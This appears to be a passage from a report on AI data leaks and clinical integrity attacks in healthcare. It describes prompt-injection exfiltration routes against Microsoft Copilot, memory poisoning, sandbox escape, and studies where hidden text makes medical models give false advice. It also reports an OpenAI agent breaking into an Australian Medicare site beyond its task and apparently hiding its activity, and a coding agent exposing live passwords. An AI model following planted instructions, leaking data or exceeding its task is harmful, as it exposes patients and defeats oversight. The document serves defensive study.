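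CoSnitch also let attackers plant lasting instructions. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, the page could add the attacker's text to Copilot's permanent memory. The United Nations University (UNU) warns that such text survived password changes, sign-outs and a change of device, and that the only reliable remedy was to review and reset the memory by hand. Microsoft has fixed CoSnitch on its servers, and Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, had a comparable weakness. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes both planted memories and a way to send data out through web previews. Microsoft has patched those flaws too.

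On 3 December 2026 Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click routes out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The work came from Cato AI Labs, which is the former Aim Labs under a new owner, so the team behind EchoLeak had returned to the same product. Each route began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the exits:

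- **Images.** Copilot put confidential data into an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server, much as in SearchLeak but without the click.
- **Saved files.** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background software later processed the file and contacted the address.
- **Code.** Copilot can run short programs in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the network. The researchers got around the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server.

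Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that, in tests of the saved-file route, data left between one and eight minutes after the employee's conversation ended, whether or not anyone opened the file. Antipov also notes that Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves the code sandbox, so a hospital relying on it would have wrongly concluded that data could not leave by the code route.

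Microsoft has closed all three routes, again with fixes on its own servers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knows of no exploitation outside its research.

### Repeated patching or successful disclosure

The attacks differ in how long Microsoft took to fix them and in what the victim had to do.

| Attack | Product | Victim's part | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
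|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ordinary question | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot, company search | One click | By 4 June 2026 | By 15 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | One click | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ordinary question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ordinary question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
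| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ordinary question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

A pessimistic view is that Microsoft keeps patching the effects of one flaw that it cannot remove. Cato's researchers lean towards this view, and Faisal quotes their verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from that conclusion, but considerable evidence supports it. Copilot was still acting on instructions in outside emails more than a year after EchoLeak. Willison observed the same pattern across the industry in 2025, when suppliers usually responded to reports of such flaws by blocking the route the data had taken.

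Bing, Microsoft's own search engine, has been a repeated problem for the company. Ravia's 2025 report showed that Bing was on Copilot's list of approved image sites. In June 2026, the SearchLeak attack used Bing as a relay. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but later that summer Cato reported another attack that sent data out through Bing. New features also created more ways for data to leave, because an assistant that can save files and run code can contact outside systems in more ways than one that can only display an answer.

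These attacks differed more than pessimistic accounts sometimes suggest. The Next Web counts EchoLeak, SearchLeak and an earlier Varonis attack, Reprompt, as three disclosures in six months, each defeating the protections added by the previous fix. But EchoLeak and SearchLeak were a year apart, and Reprompt affected only the consumer product, so it is not clear that the earlier fixes should have stopped the later attacks. SearchLeak and CoSnitch also depended on links that automatically ran an attacker's text. Microsoft could remove that feature with ordinary software changes, which would be easier than stopping an email assistant from reading email.

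On an optimistic reading, disclosure worked. In each case researchers found the flaw, reported it privately, and published only when Microsoft had a fix. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the fix reached every customer at once, whereas a hospital that runs flawed software on its own machines stays exposed until someone installs the update. Microsoft's safeguards also made the attacks harder, because the researchers had to exploit several weaknesses in a row, and each extra step gave Microsoft another place to stop the attack.

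This reading depends heavily on the claim that no criminal exploited the flaws before researchers found them. Microsoft's statement about SearchLeak is stronger evidence than Cato's about ReLeak, because Microsoft holds the server logs and Cato can only report what it has heard. Customers would have had little evidence of an attack. In SearchLeak and in the image and saved-file routes of ReLeak, Microsoft's own servers made the final request to the attacker, so a hospital's firewall would not have recorded any contact with an unfamiliar site. The flaws also existed for some time before anyone reported them, so the intervals in the table understate how long customers were exposed.

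Disclosure probably protected customers from these attacks, but that is weak evidence that it will protect them from the next one, because the public record contains only routes that researchers found and chose to report. Finding new routes is also getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's team used AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Criminals can use agents for the same purpose and have no reason to tell Microsoft what they find.

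### Rovo and the range of outward channels

It can be hard to tell whether an AI assistant can communicate with systems outside the organisation. In a case from August 2026, an administrator had switched off web search in Rovo, the AI assistant made by Atlassian, whose software companies use to track projects and keep internal documents. Rovo could still fetch web addresses.

Searching and fetching are separate functions. In a search, the assistant sends words to a search engine and receives a list of results. In a fetch, it requests a particular address, and whoever runs the site at that address receives the request. The address can contain data, as it did in CoSnitch, so a fetch can send data as well as read a page. An assistant with web search switched off therefore still meets Willison's third condition if its model can influence which addresses it fetches. An administrator could easily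 miss this, since "web search: off" sounds like a complete disconnection.

Suppose a hospital lets its referral assistant open only web addresses that appear word for word in an incoming letter. This would stop the model from writing a medical history into an address. But an attacker could still send a letter containing two addresses and learn the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has HIV, from which address the assistant opens. One choice among *n* addresses can convey up to log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among 1,024 addresses can convey up to ten bits, which is far too few to transmit a scanned letter.

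The known channels differ mainly in which software sends the data and whether a person has to do anything.

| Channel | What sends the data | Further human action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The user's browser, possibly through an approved service | None | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak |
| Link in an answer | The user's browser | A click | EchoLeak before the image stage |
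| Fetched page | The assistant's own software | None | CoSnitch; also open in Rovo |
| Saved file | Background software that processes the file | None | ReLeak |
| Program run by the assistant | The sandbox | None | ReLeak |
| Message or published change | A mail system or other connected service | None, unless someone must approve it | The GitHub connector |

Email is the referral assistant's only obvious way of sending data out, so a security team reviewing the assistant would notice the email tool immediately and might remove it, leaving the clerk to send each reply. But the summary on the clerk's screen might still load images, and a request for an image can carry data in its web address. The booking tool might also accept a free-text note, which the diary software might copy into an automatic confirmation to the patient. Although nobody would have designed the diary to send medical records,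 an attacker who could choose both the patient and the note could use it that way.

Restricting the assistant to a directory of confirmed addresses would stop the forged letter, but not an attacker who had taken over the mailbox of a listed practice. The assistant would then be sending another patient's results to an address that had received hundreds of legitimate replies.

### Whether removing one condition stops theft

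Many people conclude from Willison's argument that an assistant can safely meet any two of the three conditions, a rule Phoenix states in *The Lethal Trifecta*. Willison himself advises people who combine tools to avoid having all three. The logic is hard to fault. If an assistant has no access to private data, an attacker gains nothing by controlling it. If no outsider can influence its input, no outsider can direct it. If nothing it does has any effect outside the organisation, the data stays inside. However, an organisation may not be able to know that a condition is really absent.

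An assistant can leak private data even if a hospital has disconnected it from every file and record, because staff will still type private data into it. A nurse might, for example, paste in a discharge summary to have it shortened. In CoSnitch, a victim who had connected no apps could lose whatever they had told Copilot during the session.

Removing untrusted content is harder still, because text stored internally can still come from an untrusted source. The patient record contains letters from outsiders, and an employee, or a criminal with an employee's password, can also plant text. An assistant's memory is internal too, but both CoSnitch and Rehberger's work on the business version of Copilot showed that an outsider could write to it.

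An assistant that keeps memory between sessions can leak data even if each session looks safe when checked alone. Suppose a clerk uses the assistant on Monday to research clinics on the web, with access to patient records switched off, and on Tuesday to search the records, with web access switched off. Both sessions look safe because the first has no private data and the second appears to have no untrusted content. But if a web page planted an instruction in the assistant's memory on Monday, Tuesday's session contains that instruction as well as the patient records, and the assistant could follow it by sending the records out through any channel still open.

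Two assistants can leak data together even if neither meets all three of Willison's conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. One might read referral letters and file summaries in the patient record, but have no way to contact anyone outside the hospital. Another might read the record and send reminders to patients, but never see incoming post. If an instruction from a letter survives in a summary, the second assistant can read it there, and the pair meets all three conditions. A hospital that assessed each product separately would have approved both. To apply the test properly, the hospital has to trace where text can travel through all its connected systems, including anything that stores it for later.

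An organisation that tries to close every outward channel can't be sure it has found them all. Microsoft knows its own product better than any customer does, and it still missed a Teams service, a Bing function, a background file process and a gap in a sandbox. But software outside the model can block traffic whatever the model has been tricked into doing. That makes the outward channel a more promising condition to remove than the other two, at least for an assistant that has to read both letters and records. The sandbox in ReLeak was a barrier of this kind, though, and it failed despite the guarantee in the documentation. A hospital that relies on such a barrier should test it by trying to get harmless data out.

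The rule is sound, but an organisation can seldom be certain that it has complied. Partial removal still helps. If the referral assistant could open only the record of the patient named in the letter, a hidden channel would expose that one patient instead of everyone the clerk can look up. The rule also protects only against data theft. An assistant that cannot send anything out can still follow a planted instruction to cancel an appointment or enter a false allergy in a patient's notes.

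## Leaks that need no attacker

Hospitals also lose control of patient data through AI even when nobody attacks them. For example, a worker pastes a record into a public chatbot, or an AI assistant answers a question using a file whose owner never meant to share it. These leaks involve no planted instructions, so a prompt injection filter would not prevent them. They have five main causes.

| Cause | Who receives the data | What would stop it |
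|---|---|---|
| Staff enter data into an unapproved tool | The company that runs the tool | An approved tool for the same job, and blocks on uploads to other tools |
| An assistant finds a file that its owner shared too widely | A colleague | Correct permissions on the file |
| The product has a fault | The user, a colleague or another customer | Better testing by the supplier |
| An agent goes beyond its task | Whoever runs the agent or can read its output | Limits on what the agent can reach |
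| A model reproduces its training data | Anyone who can use the model | Removing identities before training |

### Staff using unapproved tools

In October 2026 Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool, as Diaz reported in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (2026). According to a local news report, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), the worker uploaded a spreadsheet about admissions and treatment at the Bayview Medical Center between May and September. It contained names, record numbers, dates, departments and the drugs patients received, but no Social Security numbers or financial accounts.

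The hospital discovered the upload in an internal review. It told the worker to delete the file and the conversation, asked the company behind the tool to delete the data, and offered patients a year of credit monitoring. Credit monitoring can alert patients to fraudulent loans in their name, but it can't stop a stranger from learning which drugs they take, which seems the likelier harm from this spreadsheet. Even if the worker deleted the conversation, the company may have kept a copy.

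Whether an upload counts as a leak depends on the hospital's contract with the AI company. USA Health, a hospital system in Alabama, forbids staff to give patient data to any AI service that has not signed a business associate agreement with it, the contract that American privacy law requires for suppliers handling such data. The ban applies even if the service promises to encrypt or delete the data. If an employee sent the same record to the same model through the hospital's account and a personal one, only the upload from the personal account would be a leak.

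Other hospitals disclosed similar cases in 2026. Loma Linda University Health (2026) reported that on 25 May, during an approved research study, a file of patient information went to an outside AI platform by mistake. The file may have included record numbers, birth dates and some details of orthopaedic care. Weill Cornell Medicine in New York found that patient information had been misused in radiology AI research (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). A Taiwanese summary of American reports (葉, 2026, *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*) dates the uploads of patient data to between 10 and 20 June. Weill Cornell discovered them on 6 September, eleven weeks after the last one. The data included record numbers and possibly diagnoses, but not names.

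葉 also describes an employee at the Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, a mental health facility in Washington State, who repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries. The uploads contained names, diagnoses and medication, and the state wrote to the families of 12 patients. Similar uploads affected four patients at Western State Hospital. The Lake Burien employee wanted help with paperwork, and most hospitals now use language models for that, so an approved tool would probably have removed the reason to use a personal account.

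USA Health also blocks text that looks like patient data from reaching ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but only on machines it owns. A worker can get around the block with a personal phone, and a filter that looks for names could miss data like Weill Cornell's.

Nobody has a reliable count of unapproved AI use. Bettelheim reports that 72% of officials in the Imprivata survey said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. Imprivata benefits from a high figure, and the 72% is a share of officials, not of tools or workers. An official at a hospital with thousands of staff could say yes because of one unapproved note-taking app, even if no patient data had leaked.

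Staff surveys measure the problem more directly. 葉 cites survey figures from the HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on American health privacy law: 40% of hospital staff had found colleagues using unapproved AI tools, and 20% admitted using them themselves. The second figure is probably too low, since respondents had to admit breaking a rule. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Workers Violating Patient Privacy by Uploading Sensitive Data* reports research by the security company Netskope, which found that health workers routinely expose patient data through chatbots and personal cloud storage. Netskope sells tools that monitor uploads, so it has the same interest as Imprivata.

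### The meeting assistant in Ontario

An unapproved tool can also collect data that nobody deliberately gives it. On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital discussed liver patients in an online meeting. Otter.ai, a transcription tool, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice.

*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to the hospital, sets out the facts. The Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. When he installed Otter on his own device in September 2024, the tool found the meeting in his personal calendar. Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data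 breach* that his AI agent attended the meeting without him.

Otter then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. Probably well under 65 people received it improperly, because the list included the doctors who belonged in the meeting. When the hospital asked everyone to delete the email, 53 people confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

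Otter also held the recording. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter to delete it, but he did not respond. The regulator concluded that the hospital should have asked Otter directly.

The hospital later blocked Otter and similar tools on its own network, but that would not have stopped this recording, because the tool was running under an outsider's account on an outsider's device. Removing the physician from the invitation when he left would have prevented it. A virtual lobby, where the host has to admit each participant, would also have worked if the host had noticed the unfamiliar name. The regulator recommended both measures, which cost very little and are not specific to AI.

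### Files shared too widely

The physician's invitation had been a security gap for more than a year before any software used it. Office files often have the same problem. Suppose a manager in the referral office saves a list of staff sickness, with diagnoses, in a folder every employee can open. Nobody reads it because nobody knows it's there. Then a clerk asks the assistant who could cover the desk on Friday. The assistant searches everything the clerk's login can open, finds the list, and mentions a colleague's chemotherapy in its answer.

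This was a leak even though the software enforced every permission correctly. The clerk had permission only because the manager chose the wrong folder, and her job did not entitle her to see the diagnosis. An ordinary search program would also have found the list if she had typed "chemotherapy", but the assistant found it when she was looking for something else.

The remedy is to correct the permissions before connecting the assistant, starting with folders that are open to everyone. This is tedious in a hospital with millions of files. Limiting retrieval to a short list of approved folders is quicker, but the assistant can then answer fewer questions. Leaks of this kind rarely become public, because the data stays within the organisation and the log shows only an employee's login opening a permitted file.

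### Faults in the product

Correct settings do not protect data if a software fault stops them from working. In early 2026 Microsoft confirmed that Copilot Chat had been summarising emails labelled confidential. Organisations can set a rule that stops Copilot from using emails with that label, but a coding error let it use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft detected the fault in January and began deploying a fix in February.

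It is debatable whether this was a leak. The person who saw the summary had normally written the email, and Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. But a hospital may have labelled those emails to keep them out of an AI system. An employee could also have asked for a summary of the week's work and pasted a confidential detail from it into a document for other people. Because the emails could enter Copilot's context, an attack like EchoLeak could also have reached them.

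Other faults reveal data to strangers. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

A hospital can test what a supplier's product does even though it can't inspect the code. For example, it could leave a harmless email labeled confidential in a drafts folder and regularly ask the assistant about it.

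### Agents that go beyond their task

An agent may fetch data that it doesn't need for its task. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share, and exposed live passwords. Keeping live passwords off the machines where agents work would have prevented this.

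A much more serious case began in June 2026 with an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

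The agent made the site's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Bettelheim reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, thought the agent had tried to hide its activity.

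Most of the dates below come from the tabled documents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, adds two of the government's contacts in September.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare site at about 4 to 5 a.m. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past training and evaluation runs |
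| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the flaw and notify the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
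| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public |
| 29 September | OpenAI's apology appears |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions from Australian lawmakers |

Albanese said the breach happened on 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later. It had the incident on record for at least 29 of those days.

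Albanese called the breach unacceptable, described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its argument for AI safety legislation in 2027.

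In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told lawmakers on 6 October that the company had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

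To Services Australia, this would have looked like any other break-in. It counts as a leak without an attacker only because no person seems to have intended it. The agency had not deployed the agent and could not limit its access. OpenAI could have limited that access by running the agent on a network that reached only approved sites. The agency's best protection would have been to fix the flaw in its website, which a criminal could also have used.

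### Models that reproduce their training data

Some models are trained on health records, for instance to draft discharge summaries in a hospital's own style. Unlike retrieval, training changes the model itself. The model may learn some passages well enough to repeat them, even though it does not store the records as files.

The model gives each possible next token a probability, and its chance of reproducing a passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token passage will appear about once in a million attempts, but at 0.95 it will appear 36% of the time. Repetition in the training data raises these probabilities, and medical records are repetitive because doctors often copy text from one note to the next.

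Lehman and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained a small language model on hospital notes with invented names, then tried to recover which patient had which condition, but simple methods had no meaningful success. Results for larger models are more worrying. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained models on medical material that included more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. They found memorisation was common and more frequent than earlier work had reported for general text.

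Memorisation does not always let a stranger learn something new. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) examined models trained on coded medical records. The more an attacker already knew about a patient, the more the model was likely to reveal. Someone who needs a dozen of a patient's test results to extract one more gains little, but a single rare diagnosis might be enough to identify a patient and reveal the rest of their record.

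A hospital can reduce the risk of a model reproducing its training records by removing identifying details and repeated passages before training, then testing whether the model can complete real records from their opening words. It can often avoid the risk by using retrieval instead of training on the records. Retrieval can limit each user to the records they have permission to see, and it lets the hospital delete a record later.

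### Whether ordinary leaks outnumber injection attacks

Leaks that needed no attacker have more publicly documented victims than prompt injection does. The Johns Hopkins, Washington State and Ontario cases involved 3,205 patients in total, and the Weill Cornell and Loma Linda cases add an unknown number. Google, Proofpoint and others investigated prompt injection and found attempts, but named no victims.

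However, these counts include only the incidents that somebody noticed. Otter revealed its recording by email, and Johns Hopkins could trace its leak to one worker and one spreadsheet, but a successful injection may leave no such trace. If hospitals detected one successful injection in 50, there would be about a 5% chance that 150 successful attacks all went undetected (0.98¹⁵⁰), so the absence of known victims doesn't rule out dozens of undetected thefts.

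Official figures are inconclusive. The US health department's public list of breaches has categories for hacking and for unauthorised disclosure, but none for prompt injection. It also includes only breaches affecting at least 500 people, so leaks as small as those in Washington State would not appear.

Ordinary leaks go unnoticed too, and there are many more opportunities for them. If 20% of staff use unapproved tools, as in the HIPAA Journal's figures, a hospital with 5,000 staff has 1,000 such users. If only a tenth of them pasted in patient data once a year, the hospital would have 100 leaks a year. Injection would have to succeed there about twice a week to match that, which is hard to believe while most criminals still prefer phishing. Even allowing for the poor data, ordinary leaks are very probably more common than leaks from injection.

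The number of incidents alone isn't enough to decide how a hospital should divide its security spending. An AI company that receives an unwanted spreadsheet has little reason to blackmail the patients in it, while a thief chose the data for its value. The risk of injection also depends on what the hospital has connected to its AI model. If staff only use a chatbot that can't access mail or records, most of the money should go to approved tools, upload controls and removing former staff's access. If the hospital runs something like the referral assistant, it needs protection against injection from the day the assistant starts reading outside letters, even if no other hospital has reported an attack.

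Hospitals should first pay for measures that reduce both risks. Limiting what a clerk's login can open reduces accidental disclosures by the assistant and leaves less for an attacker to steal through a planted instruction. Most other measures help with only one problem. An injection filter would not have helped at Johns Hopkins or in Ontario, and a block on uploads to public chatbots would not stop an approved assistant from emailing a stranger. Hospitals could also pay to record which texts were in the model's context each time it sent a message. Investigators could then trace a suspicious email to the letter that caused it, although the hospital would have to protect those records as carefully as the patient files copied into them.

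## False advice and altered records in clinical systems

An attacker can harm patients without taking any data. In an integrity attack on a clinical system, the attacker makes a model give false advice or put false information in a record. For example, hidden text in a referral letter could make the referral assistant leave a blood thinner out of its summary for a surgeon, who would then operate without knowing that the patient bleeds easily. Blocking outgoing traffic would not prevent this, because no data leaves the hospital.

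An attacker may not want to hurt anyone. A company might want AI assistants to recommend its supplement, and a patient might want a larger dose of an opioid.

### False answers and false entries

A false answer does harm only if someone acts on it. If a doctor doubts an assistant's answer about a drug interaction and checks another source, the error goes no further. A false entry in a patient's record lasts much longer. Later clinicians read it as part of the patient's history, AI tools retrieve it, and people copy it into new notes and letters.

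Ordinary software errors already put false entries in medical records. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim about drug use in a medical letter. If she hadn't read the letter, another doctor might have taken the claim into account when prescribing.

False entries are also hard to undo. If someone discovers a false diagnosis after six months, restoring a backup would delete six months of true entries, so staff have to find and correct each copy by hand.

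The user may not know whether a false answer has also altered a record. A chat seems temporary, but if the product saves a summary of it, a false answer can end up in the record without anyone deciding to put it there.

### Where the 94.4% figure comes from

The best-known figure on prompt injection in clinical settings is a 94.4% success rate, which Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) found in simulated conversations between patients and chatbots for *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a study published in the journal JAMA Network Open.

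The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, each with six turns. At the third turn, software added hidden text to the patient's message. Some of this text tailored an unsuitable treatment to the patient's situation, and some cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsuitable treatment at the fourth turn. They ran every scenario three times, with and without the attack, on three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

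The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations. Without it, the models made the same kind of recommendation in four of another 108. The attack worked every time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, even when it promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, but the attack succeeded in 30 of its 36 conversations overall. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the model was still giving the bad advice at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

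The attacker in this experiment could change the patient's own message, which in practice would require malicious code in the patient's browser or control of software between the patient and the model. Someone who can only write a letter to a hospital has much less access, so the 94.4% success rate does not estimate how often a hostile letter would work. The successful attacks also varied in seriousness. In 45 of the 102, the model recommended red ginseng, sometimes to patients with cancer or active bleeding but sometimes to patients with ordinary high blood pressure.

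In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three much stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed four. These results are alarming, but five attempts are too few to measure a failure rate precisely. A model that fails 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing five times in a row (0.55⁵).

### Attack success and clinical harm can diverge

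Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*) to distinguish successful attacks by severity. A simple count treats recommending ginseng for high blood pressure the same as recommending thalidomide in pregnancy, although the second is far worse. The benchmark contains 9,697 test cases based on medical exam questions and research abstracts. Most are harmless or borderline questions, and 1,226 are attacks. The false text is in the user's question in 644 of the attacks and in a retrieved document, such as a fake guideline update, in the other 582.

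The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several trained for medicine. A language model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or more as a successful attack and 3 or more as severe clinical harm.

When the false text was in a retrieved document, attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time against both Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but severe harm occurred in 1.6% of cases with Qwen and 37.5% with Llama. A hospital that compared only attack success rates would have missed this difference. Most of Qwen's failures were rated moderate, which often meant misleading framing or citations rather than dangerous instructions.

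A defence can reduce severe harm even when it lets more attacks succeed. When the attack was in the user's question, a filter that rewrote the question raised attack success against Qwen 2.5 32B from 79.1% to 83.6% but cut severe harm from 68.7% to 53.7%.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding. The comparison between Qwen and Llama used only 64 test cases, with severe harm in one case for Qwen and 24 for Llama. Across the benchmark, the rating model gave unusable verdicts on 27% of attacked answers. Lee, Jang and Choi counted those answers as unsafe, which probably inflates some of the rates. Every document test began with the false document already in the context, so the results don't account for the chance that a hospital's search would not have retrieved it.

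Restricting a model's access also does less to prevent false advice than to prevent theft. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) attacked an application that writes medical reports, running 500 trials with five commercial models. After a redesign gave each agent only the data and tools it needed, the success rate of attacks with aims outside the report, such as disclosing data, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, and no patient record leaked. But 35 attacks still worked, and 32 of them changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis. Restricting access could not prevent this, because writing the diagnosis was part of the model's job.

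### False notes that contain no instruction

An attacker can mislead a clinical model without giving it an order. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) gives the example of a newborn exposed to HIV. An AI system correctly recommended a preventive drug. After the researchers added a note claiming that a team of experts favoured reassurance, the system recommended reassurance instead.

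They call this prompt injection. Under the narrower definition used for the referral office, it is false data, like a patient's invented chest pain, because the model has followed no instruction. The newborn misses the drug either way, but the distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for instructions would not detect the false data.

The study, published in October 2026, tested medical multi-agent systems, in which several models with different clinical roles discuss a case. The researchers ran eight kinds of attack on 591 exam questions and counted how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's choice. Discussion among the models did not consistently make the attacks less successful. With Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model and in 26.8% and 21.7% against the two multi-agent systems. With Llama 3.3 70B, they succeeded in 52.2% of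 cases against a single model and in 60.9% against the one multi-agent system tested.

Discussion helps when participants make different mistakes, but here every agent read the same false note. In teams built on Llama, the attack raised the share of records on which most agents agreed on a wrong answer from about one in five to almost two-thirds. Doctors on a hospital ward are vulnerable in the same way if they all rely on one corrupted chart.

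When the researchers showed a deceived model the false text separately and asked whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported it, the model rejected the text 84–89% of the time. They used this result to build a defence in which one program separates findings, such as test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses. Another program removes any judgement that the findings do not support, and the system then decides again. This defence cut the attack success rate to 4–7%, but attackers who could rewrite their text after seeing the answer still succeeded in 27–35% of cases.

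The defence also removes some true notes. On the hardest set of questions, adding truthful context raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence in place. The defence can't catch a false laboratory value because it assumes that findings are correct.

Models also repeat false claims from hospital notes even without an attack. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) summarises a study in The Lancet Digital Health that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, apparently describing the same study, reports that the models accepted false information in 32% of the original prompts. In one case, a discharge note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models did not flag the advice as unsafe. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots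 Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an earlier study, which found that a warning in the prompt can reduce such errors.

### Missing findings and instructions in images

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because it gives the reader nothing to doubt. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid text in hospital discharge letters that made the model Gemma 3 27B write reassuring summaries. In one case, the normal summary named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated one was fluent but mentioned no disease.

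The researchers tested whether the manipulation could be detected in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A second program, trained for the purpose, translated the activations into ordinary sentences, which the paper calls verbalised thoughts. An AI judge that never saw the letter then read either the verbalised thoughts or the summary. It detected the attack in 49 of 50 cases from the verbalised thoughts and in 2 of 50 from the summaries, with almost no false alarms on clean letters.

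The method worked much less well when the hidden text promoted a drug. In one version of that attack, Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 answers, and the judge detected seven cases from the activations and none from the answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same version produced no more alarms than clean letters did. The translations may also partly reflect information already in the translating program. A hospital would need access to the model's activations to use the method, so the supplier would have to monitor a rented closed model.

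Attackers can also put instructions in medical images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists images, metadata and invisible characters as possible places to hide them. Hauke and colleagues cite work in which tiny or low-contrast text on medical images, which people did not readily notice, made models give harmful answers. In their own test on 19 medical images, one form of the drug attack changed Gemma's recommendation in 18 cases and another did so in 9. Referral letters often arrive with scans attached, and a filter that checks only the letter's text would miss an instruction in the scan.

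### Which models the researchers tested

| Study | Models | Location of the false text | Result before added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku | Patient's message | 102 of 108 attacks succeeded |
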